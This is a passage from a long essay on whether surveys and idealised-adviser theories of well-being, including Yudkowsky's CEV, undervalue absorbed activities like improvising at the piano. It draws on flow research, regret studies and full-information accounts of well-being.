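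Researchers could measure the effect by having two groups play the same unfamiliar game, telling one beforehand that chess masters train with it and the other that it is a popular way to kill time. If the second group regretted the session more, the game's reputation would explain the difference. Some regrets don't depend on reputation, though, since the waitress would still have had no lunch money for her children if nobody had ever disapproved of slot machines.

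What people want while they are absorbed is no more independent of other people's influence than what they think of it afterwards. Schüll cites estimates that 30 to 60% of gambling revenue comes from problem gamblers, so the companies that design the machines have a strong interest in making people want another spin. Gamblers Anonymous may have influenced Mollie's opinion of her gambling, but the designers influenced her wish to keep playing at least as much.

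## Whether well-being surveys miss absorbed time

National statisticians ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, or how they feel, and average the answers. They don't try to separate Ana's kind of absorption from Mollie's. An evening at the piano affects their figures only if it changes Ana's answers.

### Three ways to ask

A life-satisfaction question asks Ana how satisfied she is with her life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. She won't go through her week hour by hour to answer it. According to *SEMA3*, a paper about software for daily surveys, general questions like this one draw on people's fairly stable beliefs about themselves. Ana didn't judge her evening while it lasted, so those beliefs may not include a judgment of it. The evening's length may also have little effect on her answer because of duration neglect, the tendency to take little account of how long a past experience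 lasted when judging it as a whole.

Experience sampling puts the question much closer to the experience. In the usual version, described in the National Research Council's *Subjective Well-Being* (2013), a person carries an electronic device for a week or so and answers a short survey whenever it prompts her. Ana would hardly have to remember anything, but she would have to stop playing. *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life* (Engeser and Baumann, 2014) reports a study of 100 employees in Germany in which each set of questions took three or four minutes, long enough for Ana to lose the phrase she was playing. The prompts also stopped at nine in the evening, when she would have been about halfway through. On nights when she leaves her phone in the kitchen, she wouldn't hear a prompt. If absorbed people often miss prompts, some of their best hours will be missing from the data rather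 than underrated.

Daniel Kahneman and four colleagues designed day reconstruction as a less demanding substitute. *As cold as a fish?*, a personality study that used the method, describes how it works. Ana divides the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast, the bus and the piano, and notes what she was doing and when each began and ended. She keeps these notes to herself, so she can be frank. She then rates how she felt in each episode.

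This is close to what Ana's friend asked her to do, and it would probably produce a similar seven. Because she writes down the times, researchers can give longer episodes more weight, which deals with duration neglect. But time seems to pass quickly in flow, and if Ana wrote one hour instead of two, the session would get only half the weight in her average for the day. She would probably catch that mistake, since she knows when supper ended and that it was past ten when she stopped. How little she remembers of the playing itself is harder to make up for. Skilled golfers could say little about a putt they had just taken, and by morning Ana may remember only a few passages.

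*A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*, the 2004 paper that introduced day reconstruction, found that the reports of 909 employed women closely matched established results from experience sampling. This is reassuring for activities like meals and commuting but less so for absorption, because both methods could underrate the few hours in which people are absorbed and still agree in general.

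The OECD advises statisticians to measure feelings as well as life evaluation, and considers questions about feelings most accurate when they cover a short period, such as the past day. In a working paper for the OECD, Kudrna, Nanomi Arachchige and colleagues recommend a shortened form of day reconstruction. But countries have so far settled on a standard question for life satisfaction and not for feelings, and the figures that are easiest to compare between countries come from the life satisfaction question, which is the least directly about experiences like Ana's evening.

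### What one evening adds to a week

Suppose Ana takes part in an experience-sampling study. She is awake for 112 hours a week and gets 56 prompts, one for every two hours, so on average one of them falls during her two-hour session. At the other 55, her happiness averages 6 out of 10. If she reports a 9 at the piano, her average for the week is

(55 × 6 + 9) / 56 = 6.05.

If the interruption lowers her answer to 7, the average is

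(55 × 6 + 7) / 56 = 6.02.

If she had spent the evening as she spends most of her time, her weekly average would have been 6. One of the best evenings of her month raises that average by about a twentieth of a point.

The method does count Ana's evening, but gives it little weight because two hours are less than 2% of her waking week. Two hours of toothache would get the same weight. If what matters is how good people feel and for how long, that weight is right. Someone who finds it absurd may think that music improves Ana's life more than the time it takes would suggest. Perhaps it leaves her calmer the next day, in which case her answers to the next day's prompts should reflect that. Or perhaps the value of music in her life can't be added up by the minute. That is a serious objection to averaging feelings, but it applies equally to friendship, so it doesn't show that surveys are biased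 against absorption in particular.

However, the drop from 9 to 7 is an error, and a bigger one than it appears from the averages. Ana's usual score is 6, so an hour at the piano adds three points by her first answer but only one by her second. A council comparing activities by the hour, to choose between practice rooms and a cinema, would miss two thirds of what the piano adds. Her single answer also covers the whole two hours, even if the interruption spoiled only a few minutes. For a potter absorbed for thirty hours a week, the same error would lower the weekly average from 6.80 to 6.27.

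These numbers are invented, and it isn't clear how much a real prompt lowers an absorbed person's rating. People who rated their happiness continuously while listening to Stravinsky ended up less happy, but one prompt in two hours is much less disruptive. Researchers could prompt half of a group of pianists, leave the others alone, and compare how long each half kept playing and how they rated the session the next day.

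Life-satisfaction ratings can err in the other direction. Suppose Ana rates her life 8 instead of 7 because she has begun to think of herself as a musician. The two scales measure different things, but this increase is nearly twenty times the change the evening made to her weekly average. She might also give the same 8 after a month in which she hardly played. A man who spends as many hours absorbed in a phone puzzle game is unlikely to think of himself as a puzzler and rate his life higher for it. So life ratings may overstate the value of absorption or miss it entirely, depending on what people think of the activity.

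Well-being surveys do seem to pick up flow, though different measures pick up different aspects of it. In *Flow Activities as a Route to Living Well With Less*, a study of 500 American families, people whose leisure activities involved stronger flow tended to report greater well-being in the moment, while people who were in flow more often reported greater well-being when they looked back. These are correlations, so people who were already doing well may have found it easier to become absorbed.

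### Whether people in flow are happy

Premises 3 and 4 of the argument about Ana imply that people who look back on absorbed hours will mostly rate them too low. A remark in *If We Are So Rich, Why Aren't We Happy?* (Csikszentmihalyi, 1999) suggests the opposite. Csikszentmihalyi wrote that people in flow are not necessarily happy, because they are too involved to reflect on how they feel, and being happy would interrupt them. But afterwards, they report having been in as positive a state as it is possible to feel.

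If he is right, Ana, prompted at nine o'clock, would report being busy with a phrase and not especially happy, but the next day she would judge the time more favourably. It is unclear which report to believe. She may have felt good all along and noticed only later, or she may have felt the pleasure only when she closed the lid and then attributed it to the whole two hours. Csikszentmihalyi's interviewees, such as a composer who described how it felt when the writing was going well, were also recalling an activity at its best, which people are likely to rate highly.

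Engeser and Baumann's results are less dramatic. The employees they studied answered prompts up to seven times a day for a week, giving 4,476 usable answers. Each time, they wrote down what they were doing and rated their flow, their happiness and how tense or worried they felt, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Activity | Share of answers | Flow | Happiness | Tension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 35% | 5.28 | 4.92 | 3.01 |
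| Active leisure | 20% | 5.20 | 5.45 | 2.45 |
| Creative hobbies (part of active leisure) | 2% | 5.72 | 5.68 | 2.25 |
| Passive leisure | 10% | 4.33 | 5.24 | 2.34 |
| Chores and other obligations | 36% | 4.71 | 4.97 | 2.91 |

Creative hobbies, which included making music, painting and gardening, ranked first among 18 kinds of activity for both flow and happiness, though sport was almost level on happiness. So people can be highly absorbed and still tell a researcher at the time that they are happy. Creative hobbies took up about as large a share of these people's time as the piano does of Ana's, and accounted for only 87 answers, fewer than one per person.

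Happiness ratings are only loosely related to flow. Active leisure scored 0.87 higher than passive leisure on flow but only 0.21 higher on happiness. A survey that asked only about happiness would show little difference between an evening of sport or reading and an evening of television, and would rank work below both. If absorption is worth something beyond the happiness that comes with it, such a survey will underrate it even if people answer promptly. Asking about absorption as well would clearly improve the survey.

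### The paradox of work

Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989), in *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, followed 78 adult workers for a week with experience sampling. They counted a person as being in flow whenever she rated both the challenge and her skill above her own average. The great majority of flow occurred at work. Yet people said they wished they were doing something else more often at work than during leisure, however good the experience was. Engeser and Baumann cite five later papers that report the same paradox.

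At first sight, this is good evidence for premise 3. Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre suggested that people follow the convention that work is something to get away from, and ignore how they feel. If so, people would be discounting absorbed hours because of a general belief about work. Engeser and Baumann are reluctant to accept this explanation. If people follow convention when they report their wishes, it is hard to see why we should trust their other answers.

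Their own results suggest a simpler explanation. They suspected that the paradox came from how Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre had measured flow, because a person facing a difficult task may well want to be elsewhere. But when they measured flow directly, with ten questions, they still found slightly more of it at work than in active leisure. People at work were also less happy and more tense, which is reason enough to want to leave, and some may have been thinking of a hobby that would absorb them more. Ana could be deep in a spreadsheet and wish she were at the piano without undervaluing absorption.

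Engeser and Baumann also tested whether flow at work made people happier at the next prompt, usually about two hours later, and found no sign that it did. This suggests that the good of an absorbed hour won't reliably show up in ratings of the hours after it, though I supposed it might when Ana felt calmer the next day. The result doesn't refute Csikszentmihalyi's remark, because a person can think her morning went splendidly without being in a better mood at lunch.

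When people look back over a whole year, they mostly recall experiencing flow outside work. For *Where do people experience flow in the 21st century?* (2025), Isham, Cumming and colleagues showed 4,000 British adults three descriptions of flow and asked whether they had felt anything similar in the past year. Fewer than half said yes. Those who did named 2,121 activities, of which about two thirds were free-time activities and about a quarter were productive ones such as work. An international survey of 839 people gave similar proportions.

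Perhaps people forget their absorbed hours at the office, or don't think them worth mentioning. If so, people do overlook some absorbed time when they reflect, but an accountant overlooks more than a pianist. The comparison is rough, though, because it counts mentions rather than hours. Someone who is absorbed at work every day names work once, and may also name three hobbies she takes up once a month.

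### Knowing better and watching television

In his third year at college, Parker Schiffer kept watching Netflix when he could have been climbing or skiing, which he knew would make him happier. Aamodt (2017) reports that he made this the subject of a thesis and then of a paper with the psychologist Tomi-Ann Roberts, *The Paradox of Happiness*. In two online studies, they asked nearly 300 people about dozens of activities. Jarrett (2017) explains in *We know what will make us happy, why do we watch TV* that participants rated how enjoyable, effortful and daunting each activity was and how often they did it. They also picked the activities they thought most and least likely to bring lasting happiness.

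Participants said the more effortful activities brought lasting happiness, but they spent much more time on passive ones, such as television. The more daunting they found an activity, the less often they did it. To the researchers' surprise, effort itself didn't seem to put people off. Schiffer and Roberts therefore advise making these activities easier to start, for example by setting out an easel and brushes in advance.

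In Schiffer and Roberts's study, people favoured absorbing activities on reflection but didn't choose them on an ordinary evening. However, the study didn't measure whether the activities made anyone happy, and participants may have repeated what everybody says about exercise and screens. Convention could make people overvalue hobbies, just as it could make them undervalue work. Watching television also isn't always a mistake, since someone may be too tired to paint.

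Participants also expected to enjoy the demanding activities less while doing them, and they may be wrong about this. The employees in Engeser and Baumann's study were happier during creative hobbies than while watching television or listening to music (5.68 against 5.21). But those who were painting when prompted presumably like painting, so we can't conclude that it would make everyone happier.

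*Skills make you happy*, by Alberhasky and Raghunathan, is the closest thing to a replication. In five experiments, three online and two in a laboratory, people reported being happier when they spent time on activities in which practice improves ability. Greater flow statistically accounted for the difference. The gains were larger for people already good at the activity. This may be why Ana readily sits down at the piano while her friend, who has just bought a keyboard, turns on the television.

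### Regret after a week and after forty years

Ana could have spent her two hours on a report for work. A week later she might feel guilty that she hadn't, but in ten years she will hardly remember the report. Kivetz and Keinan (2006) argue in *Repenting Hyperopia* that guilt about indulging oneself generally fades, while the feeling of having missed out persists and often grows.

In a longer draft of the paper, Keinan and Kivetz describe asking 63 airport travellers and park visitors to recall a time they had to choose between work and pleasure. Some recalled a choice from the previous week, and others one from at least five years before. They then rated how much they now regretted their choice, from 1 to 7.

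| What they had chosen | Regret about last week | Regret about five or more years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |

In another of their studies, 69 students thought about either the winter break that had just ended or the previous year's. The first group wished, on balance, that they had studied, worked or saved more. The second group wished that they had travelled, spent or enjoyed themselves more. Twenty-four alumni, looking back forty years, were more likely than either group of students to say they had shown too much self-control.

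Thinking about distant regret also affected what people chose. Keinan and Kivetz entered 122 students in a lottery and let them choose their prize, a drugstore voucher or a subscription to a nightlife magazine. Of the students who first considered which choice they would regret in ten years, 68% chose the magazine, compared with 34% of those who considered the next day and 40% of those who weren't asked about regret. *Remedying Hyperopia*, a later paper by the same researchers, reported similar effects on real purchases, including at a shopping mall. *Let Your Older Self Decide*, a University of Vienna thesis, found no such effect among people who focus mainly on what they stand to gain, so the effect may not hold for everyone.

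The travellers' regrets have another possible explanation, because the travellers chose their own examples. Someone who still remembers choosing work over pleasure five years ago is more likely to have missed a wedding than a drink after work. Regret may have seemed to grow because people remembered only their most regrettable choices. The winter-break study largely avoids this problem, since everyone thought about the same few weeks of the year.

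A bigger difficulty for Ana is that these studies are about pleasure, much of which isn't absorbing. The researchers also used chocolate cake and a luxury cruise. Students looking back on the earlier break had a reliably stronger wish to have travelled more, but not to have enjoyed themselves more. People who explained regrets about the distant past or future often mentioned memories. With enough distance, people may favour whatever makes a good memory, which would help a week in Lisbon more than a Tuesday at the piano. Regret also doesn't always fade with distance. Keinan and Kivetz accept that compulsive shoppers and lifelong smokers are likely to keep regretting their indulgences, and Mollie would probably say the same about video poker.

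Still, on this evidence Ana's piano should gain value relative to her promotion as the years pass, whereas premise 4 requires absorbed hours to lose more value on reflection than their rivals do. Schiffer and Roberts's participants also valued demanding activities most when they thought about lasting happiness, and neglected them when they had an evening to fill. A council that looked only at how residents spent their evenings, instead of asking for their considered opinions, would probably build fewer practice rooms, and if it then asked residents while they watched television whether they were happy, most would say yes.

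## Whether an idealised self would undervalue absorption

If Ana's seven is wrong because she remembers so little of her evening, an obvious remedy is to ask what she would say if she remembered all of it, knew how every other evening would have gone and never reasoned badly. Full-information accounts and CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal for what a powerful AI should aim at, both rely on what someone idealised in this way would want.

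### Railton's adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines an actual person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and complete, vivid knowledge of herself and her surroundings. He calls this improved person A+. Something is good for A if A+ would want A to want it, supposing that A+ were about to find herself in A's position. In his example, Lonnie feels ill while travelling abroad and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse, and that clear fluids would soon help with both his illness and his homesickness. So Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, although Lonnie finds them distasteful.

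Railton asks what A+ wants for A rather than for herself, because A and A+ have different needs. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a paper that compares such accounts with Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She would benefit from looking up the times, but her fully informed self already knows them.

The same point applies to improvising at the piano. Ana-Plus knows how every phrase will turn out, so she could hardly lose herself in looking for one, and if she followed her own wishes she might never play. Railton would have her consider whether she'd want to play if she were going to be Ana again, who doesn't know what she will play next.

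### The clauses of CEV

CEV changes people in more ways than Railton does. Yudkowsky defines it as what humanity would wish under four conditions, and explains several of them with a man called Fred:

- **If we knew more.** Fred asks for box A because he thinks there is a diamond in it. The diamond is in box B, so handing him box A wouldn't really help him.
- **If we thought faster.** Someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, she would prefer a plan that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.
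- **If we were more the people we wished we were.** Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, his decision would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count it as part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense.
- **If we had grown up farther together.** The AI should predict how people would change by living with one another, instead of what each would become alone in a padded cell.

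The AI would then act where the resulting wishes agreed, giving more weight to strong and settled wishes than to weak or muddled ones. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

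A rule like this would protect Ana's piano from being scrapped. It would also make it easier for descendants who despised party games to warn us off them than for those who loved party games to promote them. But within days Yudkowsky had second thoughts about whether the rule belonged in the AI's starting instructions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has never treated coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as finished. In the 2004 text, he wrote that he might scrap it the following year. In a later comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, he still defended the basic method, in which an AI models how a person makes decisions, replaces her mistaken beliefs with accurate ones, and predicts what she would then choose. By his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he considered CEV unworkable as a goal for the first very powerful AI because it is far too complex to get right on the first attempt.

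AI developers now use simpler versions of the idea. In the constitution it published in January 2026 to set out how its model Claude should behave, Anthropic says it matters whether people who rely on Claude would endorse doing so on reflection. It also wants people to return to Claude because they get something of value from it, not out of compulsion. This is a sensible guard against encouraging compulsive use. But the reflection is that of ordinary users with ordinary memories. If Ana spent three hours absorbed in a word game with Claude and felt guilty afterwards, her reflection could count against an evening that did her good.

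Some researchers would not align AI systems with preferences at all, even idealised ones. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. A good piano teacher knows not to interrupt a pupil mid-phrase, and an assistant could follow a similar rule without anyone having to rank Ana's possible lives. But someone would still have to think of the rule, and the people negotiating might overlook it because they would not be absorbed in an activity like music at the time.

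### What an adviser could get wrong

Anyone who says Ana-Plus undervalues absorption has to explain what she gets wrong. The philosopher David Enoch compares idealising a person to checking that a watch has a good battery, in a passage quoted in a discussion of *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's outline of Sobel's argument. We check the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. In the same way, if things are good for Ana because Ana-Plus wishes for them, Ana-Plus can't undervalue anything.

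Railton's partial answer is that facts about Ana's constitution and circumstances make something good for her, and that these facts explain what Ana-Plus wants, rather than the other way round. But he identifies the relevant facts as those Ana-Plus would act on. If Ana's absorbed hours never moved Ana-Plus, they would not be part of Ana's good, and the theory would not count losing them as a loss. A critic therefore has to argue either that absorption is good whatever Ana-Plus thinks, or that Ana-Plus can't be as well informed as the theory requires.

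CEV is easier to accuse of error than Railton's definition, because it is meant to estimate what people value, not define it. But an estimate can be useful even when it is slightly wrong, so a flaw that would refute Railton's definition might matter little for CEV.

### Knowing every life from the inside

Ana-Plus has to compare the lives open to Ana before she can advise her, such as one with two evenings a week at the piano and one in which Ana takes a promotion and sells the piano. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that an idealised self can't make such comparisons, because people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

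Ana-Plus might live the lives one after another, remembering each one as she starts the next. When she gets to the birthday party, she has already worn a paper bag on her head in thousands of other lives, and she notices that this game is slower than most. She never finds out what the game is like for Ana, who isn't comparing it with anything. What she learns also depends on the order of the lives, since Ana's amateur improvising would sound different to her after a concert pianist's life than before it. Railton suggested that small changes in belief might take someone from A to A+ if their order made no difference in the end, and he admitted that this was a big "if".

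The idealised self might instead live each life with amnesia, so that every party is her first. She would recover her memories at the end, much as people who wake from a vivid dream remember both the dream and who they are. Sobel objects that remembering one life among thousands is so unlike living it that she might not be able to judge it properly. He also suggests that the process could drive her mad.

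In a 1995 paper, Connie Rosati raised a related problem about character, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. People can compare licorice ice cream with peach because eating one doesn't change their tastes. But a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness each suit a different sort of person, and living either life also makes someone into that sort of person. An adviser able to appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own from which to prefer either.

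Suppose Ana has a sister who ends every day by writing down what went well, and enjoys the writing as much as the day. An adviser can fully appreciate Ana's evenings only if she easily forgets herself, and the sister's only if she likes taking stock. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that an adviser who could do both is hard to imagine. He adds that a less demanding account, on which the adviser knows everything a person is *capable* of knowing, would escape the objection.

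Sobel has since become more hopeful about full-information accounts. In a review of Sobel's 2017 book, *From Valuing to Value*, Bramble reports two of Sobel's suggestions. An adviser could compare lives in pairs, without holding all of them in mind at once. Or she could take each life alone and work out how far the person's preferences were satisfied within it, as a figure such as 74%. Bramble thinks the second suggestion is inadequate, because a person who knows nothing of other lives isn't well informed about her own.

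The second suggestion has one attraction in Ana's case: it values an absorbed evening without comparing it with anything. Ana wanted to hear a phrase again, and did, perhaps two hundred times in one night. But Mollie, the video-poker player, wanted another hand just as often and always got it. If we counted satisfied wishes, Mollie's worst nights would score as well as Ana's best.

Sobel and Rosati's arguments seem to raise a particular problem for absorption, because an adviser compares things and an absorbed person doesn't. But the adviser wouldn't necessarily rate absorption too low. Ana-Plus might look back on the evening and see little more than a woman playing chords, or she might equally envy the woman's absorption, since with thousands of lives in her head she can never again give herself up to one tune.

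Ana-Plus would be biased against absorption if she treated whatever she couldn't recapture as worthless, because this would devalue Ana's evening more than it would devalue a promotion. But that would be a mistake in reasoning, and by definition Ana-Plus doesn't make those. She knows that part of the evening is missing from her memory, and that Ana sat down again the following Tuesday without being asked.

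Sobel also worries that an adviser who has known perfection might think an ordinary person better off dead. In a milder version, an adviser who had lived as a great pianist might hear Ana's improvising mainly as a loss. Yudkowsky traces the problem to a known inconsistency in how people evaluate changes, which is that a loss typically feels two to two and a half times as large as an equal gain. He argues that an AI would have to remove this inconsistency anyway before it could extract coherent wishes from anyone. Even if the inconsistency remained, the adviser would also look down on Ana's job and holidays, so the piano needn't rank lower relative to them.

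### What adults remember of playing

People already judge experiences that they can no longer have. Huizinga describes a four-year-old who sat on a chair and was absorbed in being a railway engine. His father could not have become absorbed in the same way by sitting there. Yet most adults remember playing like that and are glad they did. They want it for their own children, and would think a childhood without it a poor one. An adult surely differs more from a child at play than Ana the next day differs from Ana at the piano. If adults can still value childhood play, Ana-Plus should be able to value absorption without being absorbed while she gives her advice.

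This is a good reply to the claim that an adviser *must* miss the value of absorption, but it doesn't show that she would judge that value correctly. Adults may value childhood play too highly, because they remember the den in the woods and forget the wet afternoons when they were bored, and because they have heard all their lives that children ought to play. To measure the error, researchers would need to ask children how they felt while playing, then ask the same people about it thirty years later. Until then, memories of childhood are evidence that advisers can err in either direction.

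The person who knows an experience best from the inside may also not be the best judge of it. In his comment, Yudkowsky imagines himself addicted to heroin and convinced that heroin is an excellent idea. He doesn't want an AI to give him heroin because of how strongly he believes this. An adviser who had felt the full pull of Mollie's machine zone would understand it better than we do, but she shouldn't base her recommendation on that pull.

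*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* replaces the single adviser with a parliament, an idea adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of Ana, developed from different starting points and along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade votes in the parliament. One member might play every night, while another has run a department for twenty years. No member has to remember more than one life, so none needs amnesia, but no member can compare her life with all the others either. The paper treats this as acceptable because the parliament only has to produce a good enough estimate.

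The parliament could bring back a bias that the single adviser avoids. If the members argue before they vote, the head of department can describe what she has achieved, while the pianist may have little to say except that she would like more evenings like that one. The women who had to give reasons for liking a poster moved towards posters that were easy to praise. Members with human habits of argument might do the same and vote for achievements over absorbed hours. A secret ballot without speeches would reduce this risk. The bias comes from one way of combining the advisers' opinions, so it isn't a reason to reject idealised advisers in general.

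The argument from knowledge shows that an adviser's verdict on absorption would be uncertain and, if Sobel is right, would contain errors. Nobody has shown that most of those errors would undervalue absorption.

### The person Ana wishes she were

Yudkowsky's third clause raises a different worry. Suppose Ana thinks she ought to be more disciplined, and wishes she were someone who answered emails the same day, went running before work and practised scales instead of improvising. An AI that predicted the wishes of this more disciplined Ana might find that she places little value on playing chords that lead nowhere. The AI would then undervalue absorption even with all the facts about the evening, because it would be following the wishes of the person Ana hopes to become.

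Railton's adviser knows more than the person she advises and makes fewer errors in reasoning, but otherwise has the same character, so she seems unlikely to undervalue absorption. Rosati counted this unchanged character as a fault, because the account then can't help Ana decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals can be part of what already motivates her. If so, Ana-Plus also takes Ana's ideals into account, and any bias in them could affect her advice.

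Personality psychologists usually describe people by five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. Nathan Hudson and Brent Roberts reported in 2014 that the great majority of the people they surveyed wanted more of each. In a survey of more than 13,000 students in 56 countries and territories, published by Erica Baranski and colleagues in 2021, about 60% said they were trying to change their personality. Among those who described the change, about 30% were working on emotional stability, 20% on conscientiousness and 16% on extraversion.

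Many people do wish they were more conscientious, which means more organised, hard-working and self-controlled. But more of Baranski's students wanted to be calmer than wanted to be more disciplined, and worrying less about oneself probably makes it easier to become absorbed. Discipline and absorption are also more compatible than the argument assumes. Ana can lose herself in improvising partly because she once made herself practise, and Fredrik Ullén and colleagues found in 2012 that people who experience flow more often tend to be more conscientious and more emotionally stable.

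These surveys are a poor test of whether people want to be playful, because playfulness isn't one of the five traits. A student who wants to be sillier might be recorded as wanting more extraversion, more openness or no change. Students who were low on a desirable trait were also the most likely to be working on it. Someone who wants to be tidier because she keeps losing her keys isn't wishing for a life devoted to tidiness. A better test would ask people to divide ten points among traits such as organised, hard-working, spontaneous and easily absorbed. Half of them could think about the person they want to be next month, and half about the person they'll be glad to have been when they're eighty.

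People can wish to be more spontaneous, and the alumni who thought they had shown too much self-control in college seem to have wished something like this. As Elster pointed out, it is hard to become spontaneous by willpower. CEV has an advantage here, because an AI could predict what a more spontaneous Ana would want without the real Ana having to try to be spontaneous. Yudkowsky hopes CEV will preserve fun, naughtiness and "juvenile mischief", among other things, but he says he isn't sure that extrapolating people's wishes would bring out the best in human nature.

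Some of Yudkowsky's other wording is less encouraging. Before the AI works out what Fred wants, it has to determine whether Fred would want a particular desire to count at all. Ana might count her love of the piano but leave out her love of a puzzle game on her phone because she is ashamed of it, even if the game absorbs her just as deeply. Yudkowsky also suggests that CEV might not follow some social influences, such as the most appealing trashy talk show. Many people would agree with him about such shows, as many in the 1950s would have agreed about comic books.

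A filter like this would be biased against absorption that people look down on, and might favour absorption that they admire. It would also give the right result for Mollie, who wished she didn't want the machine zone, so removing the clause to protect Ana's puzzle game would leave Mollie without that protection. The other clauses might correct some of the shame, because a better-informed Ana could realise that she had only picked up her friends' opinion of phone games. But she might keep her standards even with all the facts. Whether she would then be wrong to discount the puzzle game depends on whether absorption is good for her whatever she thinks of it.

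In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines a fully informed self who converts to a religion that the facts permit but don't require. She then wants her actual self to convert too, although her actual self has no reason to. To exclude such advice, Shemmer suggests that advice should count only if someone whom the actual person has good reason to trust could see the justification for it. Ana-Plus's advice to give up the puzzle game would count if she gave it because the game was ruining Ana's sleep, but not if she had simply come to prefer serious women.

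This would block some of the bias, but Shemmer himself thinks the resulting theory no longer matches what we ordinarily mean by a person's good. He also points out that we can't fix the problem by requiring the adviser to be benevolent, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and the adviser was supposed to tell us what that is.

Of the three arguments against idealised standards, this one comes closest to showing a bias in one direction, but the evidence doesn't establish a bias against absorption as a whole. People want to be disciplined, but they also want to be calm and sociable, and researchers have hardly asked whether they want to be playful.

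### A system that keeps asking

An AI system could do harm even when acting on a correct standard. Suppose it accepts that absorption is good for Ana and tries to provide more of it. It asks her at nine o'clock how absorbed she is, listens through her phone for hesitations, and shows her a chart on Sundays. Ana starts playing to improve the chart. Measuring her absorption this often could leave her worse off, but a standard isn't wrong just because one way of acting on it fails.

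The questions could also lower Ana's ratings, as a survey prompt might. An AI that took her answers at face value would then steer her away from the piano. This bias would be systematic, but it would come from the measurements, and a designer who knew about it could correct for it.

The AI could instead learn from what Ana does, which it can observe without interrupting her. Her tea goes cold, she plays until past ten, and she is back at the piano on Thursday. But if she knows that the AI is watching, she may feel as she did when the floorboard creaked, and hiding the surveillance would wrong her in a different way. Behaviour is also a poor guide to what absorbs people, since many watch television on evenings when they could be painting. Judged by behaviour alone, Mollie is a more devoted player than Ana, and an AI that aimed at long sessions and quick returns to play would have the same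 aim as slot machine manufacturers.

Yudkowsky's imagined AI might not need to question or monitor people in this way. He suggests that it could work from a complete readout of a person's brain or an approximate model of her mind. As Nick Tarleton explained in 2010, the AI was also meant to extrapolate people's wishes once and act on the result, so it wouldn't have to check on Ana every week. The argument from application is therefore stronger against an ordinary digital assistant that keeps adjusting to its user than against CEV.

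Another possibility is to protect the conditions in which people become absorbed and otherwise leave them alone. Yudkowsky thought a good outcome of CEV would be a small set of background rules, simple enough for people to learn, rather than an AI that optimised every detail of their lives. For example, a rule that employers may not contact staff after seven in the evening would give Ana her two hours without anyone needing to know how she spends them.

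Leaving people alone has limits too. Somebody has to decide which conditions to protect, because a casino that never closes also lets people be absorbed for hours without interruption. The designers would have to check periodically whether the rules were working and for whom.

They wouldn't need to ask many people. Suppose that 10,000 pianists use the practice rooms, and that their ratings of an evening have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the council asked 400 of them, chosen at random, once a year, the standard error of the average would be

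2 / √400 = 0.1,

so the average would usually be within about 0.2 points of what it would have been if everyone had answered. The other 9,600 would play undisturbed. The council could also ask 200 of the 400 during the evening and 200 the next day, to learn how much the timing of the question changes the answers. The difference between the two groups would have a standard error of √(2²/200 + 2²/200) = 0.2 points, small enough to detect a drop of two points easily.

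A council can rely on sampling because it needs only the average. An assistant that tailored Ana's evenings would need to know about Ana herself, since the averages of other pianists might not apply to her. Yudkowsky advises people who want to help a friend not to go beyond what the friend would readily agree to. An assistant could follow this advice by asking Ana once, on the train in January, what she wants from her evenings and whether she wants help with them. She might ask it to hold her calls on Tuesdays and never to mention the piano.
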